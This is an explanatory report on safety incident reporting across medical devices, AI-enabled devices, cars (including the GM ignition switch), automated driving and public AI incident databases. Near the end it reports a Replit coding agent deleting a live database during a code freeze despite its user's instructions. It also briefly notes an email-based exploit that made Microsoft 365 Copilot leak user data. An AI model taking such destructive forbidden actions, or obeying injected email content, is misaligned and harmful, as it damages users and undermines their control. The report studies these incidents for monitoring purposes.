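Many reports arrive late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* describes an analysis of about 4.4 million reports that manufacturers submitted between September 2019 and December 2022. They sent 71% within 30 days and 13.6% later, and the other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal where the analysis appeared, announced in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That total must include the reports with missing or invalid dates, because only about 600,000 reports had valid dates showing they were late. About 400,000 of those came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

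Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, which makes infusion pumps, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records, not from customer complaints. Searching routine records for missed failures is good practice, but it can produce a misleading trend. If an analyst plots the reports by the date the FDA received them, the pumps will seem to have suddenly become less reliable. Plotting them by the date of the event avoids this, provided the manufacturer filled in that date.

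Some manufacturers have permission to combine many events in one summary report. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) summarises a study of these reports by Zhou and colleagues. They found 6,308 summary reports containing 159,503 events, an average of 25 each, so counting reports instead of events greatly underestimates the total. Event counts can also be too low. Manufacturers entered "1" as the number of events in 423 reports, which contributed to an undercount of 11,902. In 38% of the summary reports, they chose "insufficient information" as the device problem.

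### Looking for a signal without exposure

An analyst who does not know how often people use a device can still ask what its reports are about. Suppose MAUDE has 400 reports on one infusion pump, and 20 of them describe it stopping without an alarm. Comparable pumps have 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe the same fault. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

PRR = (20/400) / (100/10,000) = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5

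If silent stops made up the usual 1% of this pump's reports, there would be four of them instead of 20. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

exp(ln 5 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/400 + 1/100 − 1/10,000)) ≈ 3.1 to 8.0

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Like the odds ratio for the mechanics' reports, the ratio would stay the same if the manufacturer reported only half of all events.

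But a ratio of 5 does not mean that the pump is five times as likely to stop silently. MAUDE has no figures for how much each device is used, so the next table adds invented ones.

| | This pump | Comparable pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 5 million |
| All reports | 400 | 10,000 |
| Reports of silent stops | 20 | 100 |
| Silent stops as a share of reports | 5% | 1% |
| Reported silent stops per million uses | 20 | 20 |

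With these figures, the pump stops silently just as often as the others. Its ratio is high because it has far fewer reports of other problems, so it is probably a good choice for a hospital. If nurses had used it only 100,000 times, it would have 200 silent stops per million uses, ten times the usual rate, but its ratio would still be 5.

A surge in reports of one problem can also hide another. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the pump for a leaking seal, and 1,600 reports of leaks come in. Silent stops are now 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio falls to 1, although the pump stops silently as often as before. Publicity can also raise the ratio without any change in the pump, for example if a news story leads nurses to report every silent stop of this one model.

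A high ratio is a reason to read the 20 reports. The analyst can check whether the pumps came from the same lot and whether the manufacturer examined any of them, since MAUDE has fields for both. The analyst can then ask the manufacturer how many pumps are in use.

### Defibrillator leads

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. A wire called a lead carries the heart's signals to the device and the shock back to the heart. Damage to the lead can go unnoticed until the device gives an unnecessary shock or fails to give a needed one.

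Two defibrillator leads had failure rates high enough to prompt recalls. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis tended to fracture, and the insulation of Abbott's Riata wore away. Doctors had implanted more than 200,000 of each, according to *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*. Hauser and colleagues searched MAUDE and found 22 deaths they could link to failures of the Riata. The same search found five deaths related to another Medtronic lead, the Sprint Quattro, which had not been recalled. These numbers are not enough to determine which lead was more dangerous, because MAUDE does not record how many patients had each one. Doctors may also have looked harder for lead failure after a death if they knew the lead was under a safety warning.

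Studies that follow a known group of patients can estimate a death rate. One found a single death from lead failure among 4,358 Riata patients. That rate would mean about 46 deaths in 200,000 patients, roughly double the number in MAUDE, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 260, so the study does not show that MAUDE missed any deaths. For the Fidelis, a comparison with the Quattro found no difference in survival after adjusting for differences between the patients, and few of the Fidelis fractures seem to have been fatal.

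Lead failures are much more common than deaths, so follow-up can measure their rate more precisely. The meta-analysis *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance* found 1,265 failures in 136,509 lead-years, or 0.93 per 100 lead-years. Fidelis leads contributed 35,300 of those lead-years. Cardiologists generally accept a failure rate of 0.5% a year, which would mean about 177 failures among the Fidelis leads. Random variation would rarely change that total by more than about 27, so a failure rate even 50% higher than the accepted one would be easy to detect.

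Follow-up can still miss a fault that takes years to develop. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis followed leads for only two or three years on average. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* gives failure rates of 2–5% at one year and 28–40% at eight years, though including recalled leads may have raised these figures. An average failure rate per lead-year doesn't show this increase if most of the leads are new. MAUDE can record the year a doctor implanted a failed lead, but not the ages of the leads that still work.

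Doctors may also learn of a problem from registries before the manufacturer tells them. Biotronik introduced its Linox lead in 2006. According to *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate of a widely used implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, the lead's high failure rate became public only through several small registries independent of the manufacturer.

### AI devices in MAUDE

In January 2019, a hospital patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses software to assess the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the first result was wrong. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury. Its investigation then found that one of its analysts had made a mistake and the software had worked properly. A false negative like this is a latent error in the patient's care, because it looks the same as a correct negative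 until the patient becomes ill or has another test.

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product codes accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One was for a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes, and the other was for a home glucose meter with a phone app. According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product codes in its table account for only 82%. The concentration is high on either figure, though the researchers acknowledge that it may partly reflect some manufacturers reporting more diligently than others.

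Report counts are also a poor guide to severity. Many of the reports about the glucose meter described user errors, such as using expired test strips. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out that device classifications have no codes for AI. Researchers therefore have to compile a list of devices and match reports to it, and their totals can be quite different. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 events for 36 of the 691 devices it covered, about half as many as Babic and colleagues found. Reuters used the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices for *As AI enters the operating room,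 reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) and found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025.

Very few reports explain what the AI did. At least 115 (about 8%) of the 1,401 reports that Reuters found mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The algorithm may have contributed to some of the other events without the knowledge of whoever reported them. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an early study of 266 events, which attributed 82% to problems acquiring the data the AI needed and 11% to the devices themselves, including their algorithms.

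Basic facts are often missing too. In the reports that Babic and colleagues studied, manufacturers left out the date of the event in 32% of cases, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing in 30%, compared with 13%. None of the reports gave a location, so an analyst could not tell whether a device had failed repeatedly at one hospital. The two deaths were also misclassified. Both people who died used the glucose meter, but according to the reports, their deaths were unrelated to it.

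Outsiders usually have to rely on the manufacturer's explanation. Reuters found 16 reports of Medtronic heart monitors missing abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said its device had missed only one, and blamed some of the other cases on how the data appeared on screen. It would not fully explain each case.

Reuters also examined TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the system's first three years on the market. The manufacturer added AI in 2021, and the FDA has since received at least 100 reports, or roughly nine times as many per year. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown the wrong position. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The increase would be unremarkable if surgeons were using the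 system nine times as often. Comparing the share of reports about position errors before and after 2021 would avoid that problem, but the earlier share would be based on only eight reports.

### Faults that no single report can show

Some AI faults cannot be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 turn out to have it. If the estimates were right, about 80 would have the disease, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. A result of 30 is more than twelve standard deviations below the expected 80, so the device is clearly unreliable. But a doctor who sees only one of these patients, and finds that the patient is healthy, has no reason to report a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease.

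A device can also become less accurate over time. The relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses may change (concept drift), or the hospital may start to see a different mix of patients (covariate shift). MAUDE has no category for either. It also has no way to report that a device works worse for one group of patients. For example, a skin cancer program might give more false alarms for pale patients because it relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, but each false alarm would look like an ordinary mistake.

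Doctors may also stop using a program they find unhelpful. Babic and colleagues point out that this is not normally a reportable problem, so the manufacturer and the FDA might never hear of it.

They suggest that manufacturers submit a report every quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or if the device is now used under different conditions. The reports could also compare performance across groups of patients. These reports would add the totals that individual reports lack, but the manufacturer would need to find out whether the device's predictions were correct, which may take months or require further tests.

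### The case for passive reporting

MAUDE is a passive system, meaning the FDA waits for others to send reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues defend this approach in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* and propose something similar for general-purpose AI models. Active monitoring requires staff and equipment from the start, and its designers must decide what to measure. People who send reports can describe a problem that nobody thought to look for. In one report that Reuters found, someone complained that an AI program for prenatal ultrasound was mislabeling parts of the fetus. The manufacturer denied that this indicated a safety problem, but an engineer could test the claim.

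Passive reporting is also cheap for the regulator. The FDA says its seven older databases for drugs, devices, food and other products cost about $37 million a year to run and handled about 6 million reports. That is about $6 per report, excluding the much larger amount of work manufacturers and hospitals do to write the reports.

The main weakness is that people have to notice an event, suspect the device and then report it. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, by CEPR, a think tank critical of the FDA, cites a 2012 government report estimating that hospitals' incident systems recorded only 14% of the harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients. That figure covers all kinds of harm, and the share for devices may differ. But an event that staff do not report within their own hospital is unlikely to reach the FDA.

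Recalls provide a rough test of how much passive reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, of which 43 had been recalled. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices with at least one report or notice, 27% had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest. A report or notice is therefore a useful warning sign, though widely used devices may have more chances to attract both reports and recalls.

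Ren and colleagues found no report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and only 14 had a report in MAUDE. Their data do not show whether those reports came before the recalls, so MAUDE could have given advance warning for at most a third of the devices.

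## Car defect reports, the General Motors ignition switch and automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has collected regular reports from carmakers on possible defects since 2003. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, most manufacturers also report how many vehicles they produce, which gives the regulator a rough measure of exposure that MAUDE lacks. Yet NHTSA received complaints about a faulty General Motors (GM) ignition switch for more than ten years without identifying the fault. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths by June 2015.

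### What carmakers report

Congress provided for the reports in the TREAD Act of 2000, and NHTSA set out the details in *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002). Companies that make at least 5,000 light vehicles a year must send two kinds of material every quarter:

- counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports, sorted by vehicle system
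- documents on individual cases, including all claims of death or injury and copies of field reports from people other than dealers, such as the company's own engineers

The counts use 24 codes, such as steering, electrical, airbags and fire. A car can have over 15,000 components, and many fit more than one code. NHTSA staff told the auditors that a manufacturer could classify a faulty airbag part located inside a seat as airbags, seats or electrical. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA let them decide. Some companies avoided the word "fire" in their field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead.

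Four analysts screened these reports with statistical tests and a text filter. Consumer complaints, NHTSA's main source, arrived separately. In 2014 one employee did the initial screening of all the complaints, about 330 each working day, in half his working time. Assuming an eight-hour day, he had about 44 seconds per complaint. He forwarded about 10% to eight specialists.

### A switch that turned too easily

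A spring and plunger inside the ignition switch hold the key in the "run" position. GM specified that turning the key to "accessory", which shuts off the engine, should take a torque of 20 newton-centimetres (N-cm), plus or minus 5. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured a switch from a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt that turned at 9.24 N-cm.

General Motors (2014) estimated in internal slides that a key ring would have to weigh about 0.8 to 0.9 kg to turn a 10 N-cm switch by its weight alone. A fob and three keys weigh 92 g, but GM had recorded a jolt of 13 times gravity when a test car hit a pothole, which would make those keys pull as hard as a 1.2 kg weight. That is just short of the load needed to turn a 15 N-cm switch, the weakest that the specification allowed. The calculation treats a brief jolt as a steady pull, so it is only a rough guide. A driver's knee could also knock the keys.

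If the key turned, the driver lost the engine, power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate. GM engineers knew about the stalls by 2004. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014), a lawyer GM had hired to investigate the delay, reported that the engineers did not understand the effect on the airbags, so they did not consider the stalls a safety issue and debated whether any possible fix was worth its cost. In late 2005 GM told dealers to have customers carry fewer keys and to fit an insert that narrowed the slot in the key.

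The ignition switch case needs the four dates used in the Dalmellington case, plus the date of the change in production and the date of the recall.

| Date | The ignition switch |
|---|---|
| Introduced | Around 2001–2002, when GM chose and approved the design for the 2003 Saturn Ion |
| First effect | By May 2003, when a driver complained to NHTSA of an Ion stalling on a highway |
| Changed in new cars | Approved April 2006; in production by about November 2006 |
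| Discovered | February 2007, when a Wisconsin state trooper linked the key position to airbags that had not inflated |
| Reported | June 2007, when GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA |
| Recalled | From 7 February 2014 |

GM had thus strengthened the switch before the trooper made the connection. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, argued that GM could have avoided the defect, because in 2001 it could choose between a short spring and plunger and a long one that made the key much harder to turn.

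A trooper investigating a fatal crash of a 2005 Cobalt noticed that the key had been in the accessory position. He searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints of Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. Two NHTSA employees reviewed his report in 2007, but neither recorded his explanation.

### One fault under several codes

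The auditors found descriptions of the same fault under very different codes. NHTSA's contractors had coded the 2003 complaint, and GM had coded the other four documents.

| Document | What it described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, September 2003 | Driver's knee hit the keys and a Saturn Ion shut off | Unknown or other; headlight switch |
| Field report, March 2005 | Driver's knee hit the key holder and a Cobalt stalled | Engine and engine cooling |
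| Service bulletin, uploaded February 2007 | Key turned by accident and electrical systems lost power | Steering |
| Field report, May 2007 | Driver's knee hit the key ring and a Pontiac Solstice shut off | Electrical |
| Claim for the fatal crash, with the trooper's report | Key in accessory position; airbags did not inflate | None of the listed systems |

Some of these codes are defensible, because the engine did stop and the switch is an electrical part. But each describes only part of what happened, so an analyst counting airbag reports would have missed the stalls, and one counting engine reports would have had little reason to think of airbags.

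The stalls were valuable evidence because they were much more common than the airbag failures. GM's slides list 407 reports that might involve a turned key. Of these, 23 alleged that airbags had failed to inflate, and 246 recorded only that a dealer had fitted a key insert. The remaining 138 were reports of possible stalls, six times as many as the airbag reports.

Consumer complaints were also a misleading guide to severity. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries reported by manufacturers. High sales are unlikely to explain the gap, since they would tend to raise all three rankings.

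### Two switches with one part number

The GM engineer who had approved the weak switch, Ray DeGiorgio, also approved the stronger spring and plunger in 2006. He kept the old part number, which violated GM protocol, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). A GM investigator later noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. DeGiorgio denied that it had when asked in 2009, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). He has said he does not remember authorising the change.

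Unrecorded changes were not unusual in the industry. Amend (2014), in *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*, reported that carmakers had asked Delphi, which made the switch, for 120,000 engineering changes in the previous year, and that only 40% included an updated part number. Many of the rest may have been trivial, but investigators could not have told which from the part numbers. AI providers create a similar problem if they update a model without changing its name.

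GM's slides compare reports by model year. The last two columns give rates per 100,000 vehicles per year. The final column excludes the 246 key inserts because these partly reflect how dealers responded to the service bulletin.

| Model year | All reports | Airbag failures | Rate, all reports | Rate without key inserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 248 | 11 | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| 2006 | 134 | 7 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
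| 2007 | 22 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The rate fell sharply from 2006 to 2007, but it had also fallen from 2005 to 2006, when GM knew of no change. The 2007 model year also included some cars with the old switch and some with the new one. Airbag failures alone would not have revealed the change. The 2006 cars had seven and the 2007 cars had five, when equal rates would have given about six each. GM placed four of the five 2007 cases after the new switch came in. If that is right, those four failures probably had another cause, but the company was never sure of the changeover date.

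GM was also puzzled that the Saturn Ion, which had the same switch, had only two airbag failures, both unconfirmed. The Ion's crash recorder did not store data when the key was in the accessory position, so GM could not get the evidence it had for the Cobalt. NHTSA had other evidence, including nine complaints of Ion airbags that did not inflate, which appear in the auditors' selective timeline.

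In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer solved the problem by taking switches apart and finding that they were different. McSwain Engineering measured a new replacement switch at 17.57 N-cm, almost twice the torque of the 2005 switch. GM had tested 44 cars in a salvage yard in 2012, and its slides show a difference, with 99% confidence, between original switches from before and after November 2006. Delphi confirmed the change in October 2013.

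### What the records needed

A useful record of a Cobalt crash would have listed the faulty part separately from its effects and identified the version of that part. The entries below are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | What an analyst could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected part | Ignition switch | Group stalls and airbag failures together |
| Sequence | Key turned; engine stopped; airbags did not inflate | Find other events with the same beginning |
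| Key position at impact | Accessory, from crash recorder | Separate this fault from other airbag failures |
| Date of manufacture | March 2005 | Look for a change within a model year |
| Switch revision | Original spring and plunger | Compare the old switch with the new one |
| Earlier repairs | Switch never replaced | Exclude cars with a different switch from the factory one |

The key position would probably have been the most useful information. GM had 23 crashes in which airbags allegedly failed to inflate, and the recorder showed the key in "accessory" or "off" in 14 of them. A car with a working switch should almost never crash with its key in either position, so even a few such records would have justified an inquiry, with no need to calculate a rate.

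A record of the switch revision would have explained the difference between model years. It would also have helped with repairs, because a mechanic could not tell an old switch from a new one by its part number. In March 2014 GM extended the recall to model years up to 2011, although the new switch had gone into production long before. But NHTSA could have found the danger without revision records, since the trooper's report already linked the key position to the airbags.

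### How NHTSA missed the connection

In September 2007 an NHTSA screener proposed an investigation of airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal that November without recording its reasons. According to staff, its members thought the airbags had stayed shut because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An airbag investigator also argued that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. The panel wanted NHTSA to keep watching for new cases, but the screener responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. Another screener considered reviving the proposal in 2010 but decided against it because complaints were falling.

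The DOT Office of Inspector General attributed much of this to poor training. Staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no background in statistics. Three screeners who handled airbag cases, including one NHTSA had hired to review child seats, had no training in airbags.

NHTSA also had not worked out what scores the tests should give for a car with no defect, so it could not tell a real signal from random variation. Nuclear plants face the same false-alarm problem when they track minor events. One test gave different results when staff reran it, although its developer said that the same data in the same order should always produce the same result.

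In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's text filter could not read. Staff noticed only after the recall. NHTSA had reviewed one of the 13 airbag field reports from 2012 and 2013 that the auditors thought might involve the switch. The filter had a latent failure, which staff could have found with a simple proof test, such as checking each quarter that a known report from every manufacturer came through.

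The ignition switch defect is easier to spot in hindsight. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models over 11 years, covering all kinds of problems, and only 72 mentioned an injury. The agency pointed out that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had handled about 1.6 million records in a decade and that its investigations had led to 1,889 recalls. A Republican report in the House of Representatives still concluded that NHTSA should have discovered the fault seven years before the recall, according to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014).

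NHTSA may also have set its threshold for investigations too high. About 70% of its investigations from 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. Such a high rate avoids wasted work, but it probably means the agency turned down many cases with a lower, though still worrying, chance of a defect. Some screeners had stopped proposing investigations of problems similar to ones managers had already rejected.

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It began to track early inquiries in a case management system, brought crash investigators into panel meetings, and told staff to consider whether a symptom in one system could cause a failure in another. It also planned software that would search its databases together. In a follow-up audit of earlier recommendations, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan but had not carried it out.

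### Crash reports on automated driving

For automated vehicles, NHTSA chose to collect individual crash reports quickly instead of waiting for quarterly totals. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, applies to named companies and to two kinds of system. An automated driving system is designed to do all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention at all times. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

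| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | Report | Report |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report | Report |
| Airbag inflated | Report | Report |
| Vehicle towed away | Report | No report for this alone |
| Property damage above a threshold | Report | No report for this alone |

The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

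The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days of learning of them and less severe ones monthly. According to the Automotive Service Association, they no longer have to report minor automated-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. Usually only one company now has to report each crash, and companies update a report only when they have new information. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore result from the new rules alone. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* described plans to make the order permanent before it expired in April 2026. NHTSA was still publishing new reports that May.

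NHTSA's public files under the amended crash-reporting order cover crashes reported up to 15 May 2026. Anyone counting crashes has to combine reports with the same incident number, because one crash can have several updates or reports from more than one company. The totals are still a poor basis for comparing companies because, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies need not report how many vehicles they have or how far these travel.

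Mileage would not be enough either, because companies learn about different shares of their crashes. Automated vehicles usually have extensive sensors and send data back to the company. Many cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners and transmit much less, so the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. The next table compares two imaginary makers of Level 2 systems.

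| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 200 million | 50 million |
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 50 |
| Share the company learns of | 90% | 20% |
| Reports to NHTSA | 90 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Company A files nine times as many reports as B. After adjusting for mileage it still looks more than twice as dangerous, although B's system actually crashes twice as often. A fair comparison needs both corrections:

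crash rate = reports / (miles × share of crashes detected)

It would also have to account for where people use the systems, since a motorway and a city street have different risks.

The reporting form has a field for the version of the automation system, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential. It can ask the same for the description of the crash and for whether the vehicle was operating under the conditions the company designed the system for. When NHTSA withholds the version, outside researchers cannot tell whether a change in crashes followed a software update.

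## Public databases of AI incidents

Carmakers and medical device companies must report some AI failures because of the products they sell. Most other companies that develop or use AI have no such duty. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues noted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that the vast majority of AI systems in use in May 2026 fell outside any reporting scheme. Several groups therefore collect incidents from news stories, court papers and security researchers' websites.

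### Five collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both cover AI of every kind. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also includes disputes over how organisations use the technology. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications to AIID records. The newest collection covers AI agents, which act through tools such as email or a command line. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection's contents as of 5 September 2026.

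| Collection | Sources | What qualifies | One record | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Mostly news reports, which anyone can submit and editors review | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An incident with one or more reports | Incident numbers up to 1,697 in September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News articles, which language models select | Actual harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to harm | A cluster of articles about one event | About 10 to 30 new records a day |
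| AIAAIC | Public sources, which editors select | A public event that causes or could cause harm, or a controversy | An incident or controversy | Over 2,000 |
| MIT tracker | The AIID | Presence in the AIID | An AIID incident with added codes | At most that of the AIID |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, research papers and other databases | An event or test that involves an agent's tools, access or autonomy | An event, campaign or vulnerability | 487 |

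The figure for AIAAIC comes from *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which pools 9,705 articles from AIAAIC, the OECD and an MIT collection. All three depend on news media, so combining them adds text but does little to reveal events that journalists missed.

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) decide whether each new report describes a known incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline reported that 24 workers went to hospital, and another that 54 needed treatment. The AIID lists both stories under one incident. By September 2026, the database's front page showed report numbers up to 7,977. These numbers are identifiers, so the actual number of reports may differ slightly.

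The OECD's process is largely automatic. A news service called Event Registry groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events and tags those that involve AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 tagged events a day go to a small language model, which discards the ones that seem irrelevant. A larger model classifies each remaining event, then classifies its articles separately, and the event receives the most common label among the articles. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar existing records and determines whether it belongs with any of them. The page gives the average output as about 10 records a day in one place and 30 in another, which is equivalent to about 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

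Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates for the agent registry and merged 115 duplicates. Each remaining record links to a source and quotes it, although a quotation shows only that someone made the claim, not that it is true. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of how often two people labeling independently would agree. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

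### Harm, near harm and hazard

One of the AIID's earliest entries concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) uses it as an example of near harm, which the AIID counts as an incident. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so a car that ran a red light and hit nobody would be a hazard. Comparing the AIID with the OECD's database would therefore require adding the OECD's hazards to its incidents or removing near harm from the AIID.

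The AIID category closest to a latent failure is the "issue", an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The database's editors plan to align issues with the OECD's hazards. But a hazard can be either a near miss that has already happened or a fault that has had no effect so far, so an analyst looking for latent failures would have to read the entries to tell them apart.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". This excludes any fault that a company finds and repairs in private. But AIAAIC does have entries on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and on industrial waste from a Microsoft one. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects that no AI application caused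 either problem. Both entries may belong in a list of controversies, but anyone counting AI failures would have to exclude them.

In the agent registry, Kumar and colleagues record separately whether a real party suffered a consequence. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. Reddy and Gujral's paper on the flaw calls it a real-world exploit in its title, but Kumar and colleagues code it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Only 184 of the registry's 487 records involve actual harm. The reporting laws that apply to AI generally cover only serious incidents, so they leave out many events that all these collections would accept.

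### Coding by harm and by cause

Two of the main schemes for coding AI incidents describe the harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. The MIT domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains.

Two other taxonomies classify the causes of incidents. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault led to the incident. Coders label each entry "known" or "potential", depending on the evidence. The MIT causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

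In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

| | CSET harm taxonomy | GMF taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Possible entry | Tangible harm; has occurred; loss of data | Goal: write software. Method: language model (known). Failure: no barrier between the agent and live data (potential) |
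| What it keeps | Someone suffered a real loss | What the agent was for and why it may have failed |
| What it loses | Why the agent could delete the data | How much the owner lost |
| An event it would group with this one | A warehouse robot destroys a server | An agent with the same access deletes a test file |

The GMF entry is more useful for finding latent failures, because the agent that deleted a test file may have the same fault and could do more damage next time. Coding by effect similarly split reports of the General Motors ignition switch fault among steering, engine and electrical systems. But the cause in the GMF entry is partly a guess. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions, or the developers may have relied on instructions where they needed an access control. Neither entry shows when the developers gave the agent access to the live database, which is when a dormant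 period would start.

The MIT causal taxonomy would probably classify the deletion as an unintentional act by an AI after deployment. Many accidents with deployed systems would have the same three codes. The agent registry is more detailed and codes the Replit agent as semi-autonomous, because the agent ran several damaging commands without approval for each one but was still working on a task from its user.

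Sidhu and colleagues report that coders have not applied any of these schemes to the whole AIID. In September 2024, when it had more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET codes and 188 had GMF codes, so each scheme covered less than 30%. Coding the rest would not be simple, because the GMF taxonomy assumes a technical failure, and someone who makes a deepfake may be using software that works as designed. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that categories go out of date. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of methods from before the transformer, the design behind current language models.

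### Automating the editors' work

Russo and colleagues tested whether software could find the right incident for a new report. They used an AIID snapshot from October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then compares the report's vector **a** with each incident's vector **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

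A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The software ranks the incidents by similarity, and an editor can check the top matches. The correct incident was among the first three for 98.2% of 475 test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. Using only the titles reduced the best model's result to 77.2%. In a separate experiment that added training reports in date order, it reached 95.3% with the full training set.

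Every test report had a matching incident, so the experiment did not show whether the software can recognise a new incident. If an editor wrongly attaches a new event to an old incident, the count misses a second occurrence of the same fault. Software that matches descriptions of the same event also may not find different events with the same cause, because journalists may describe two accidents involving the same software fault very differently.

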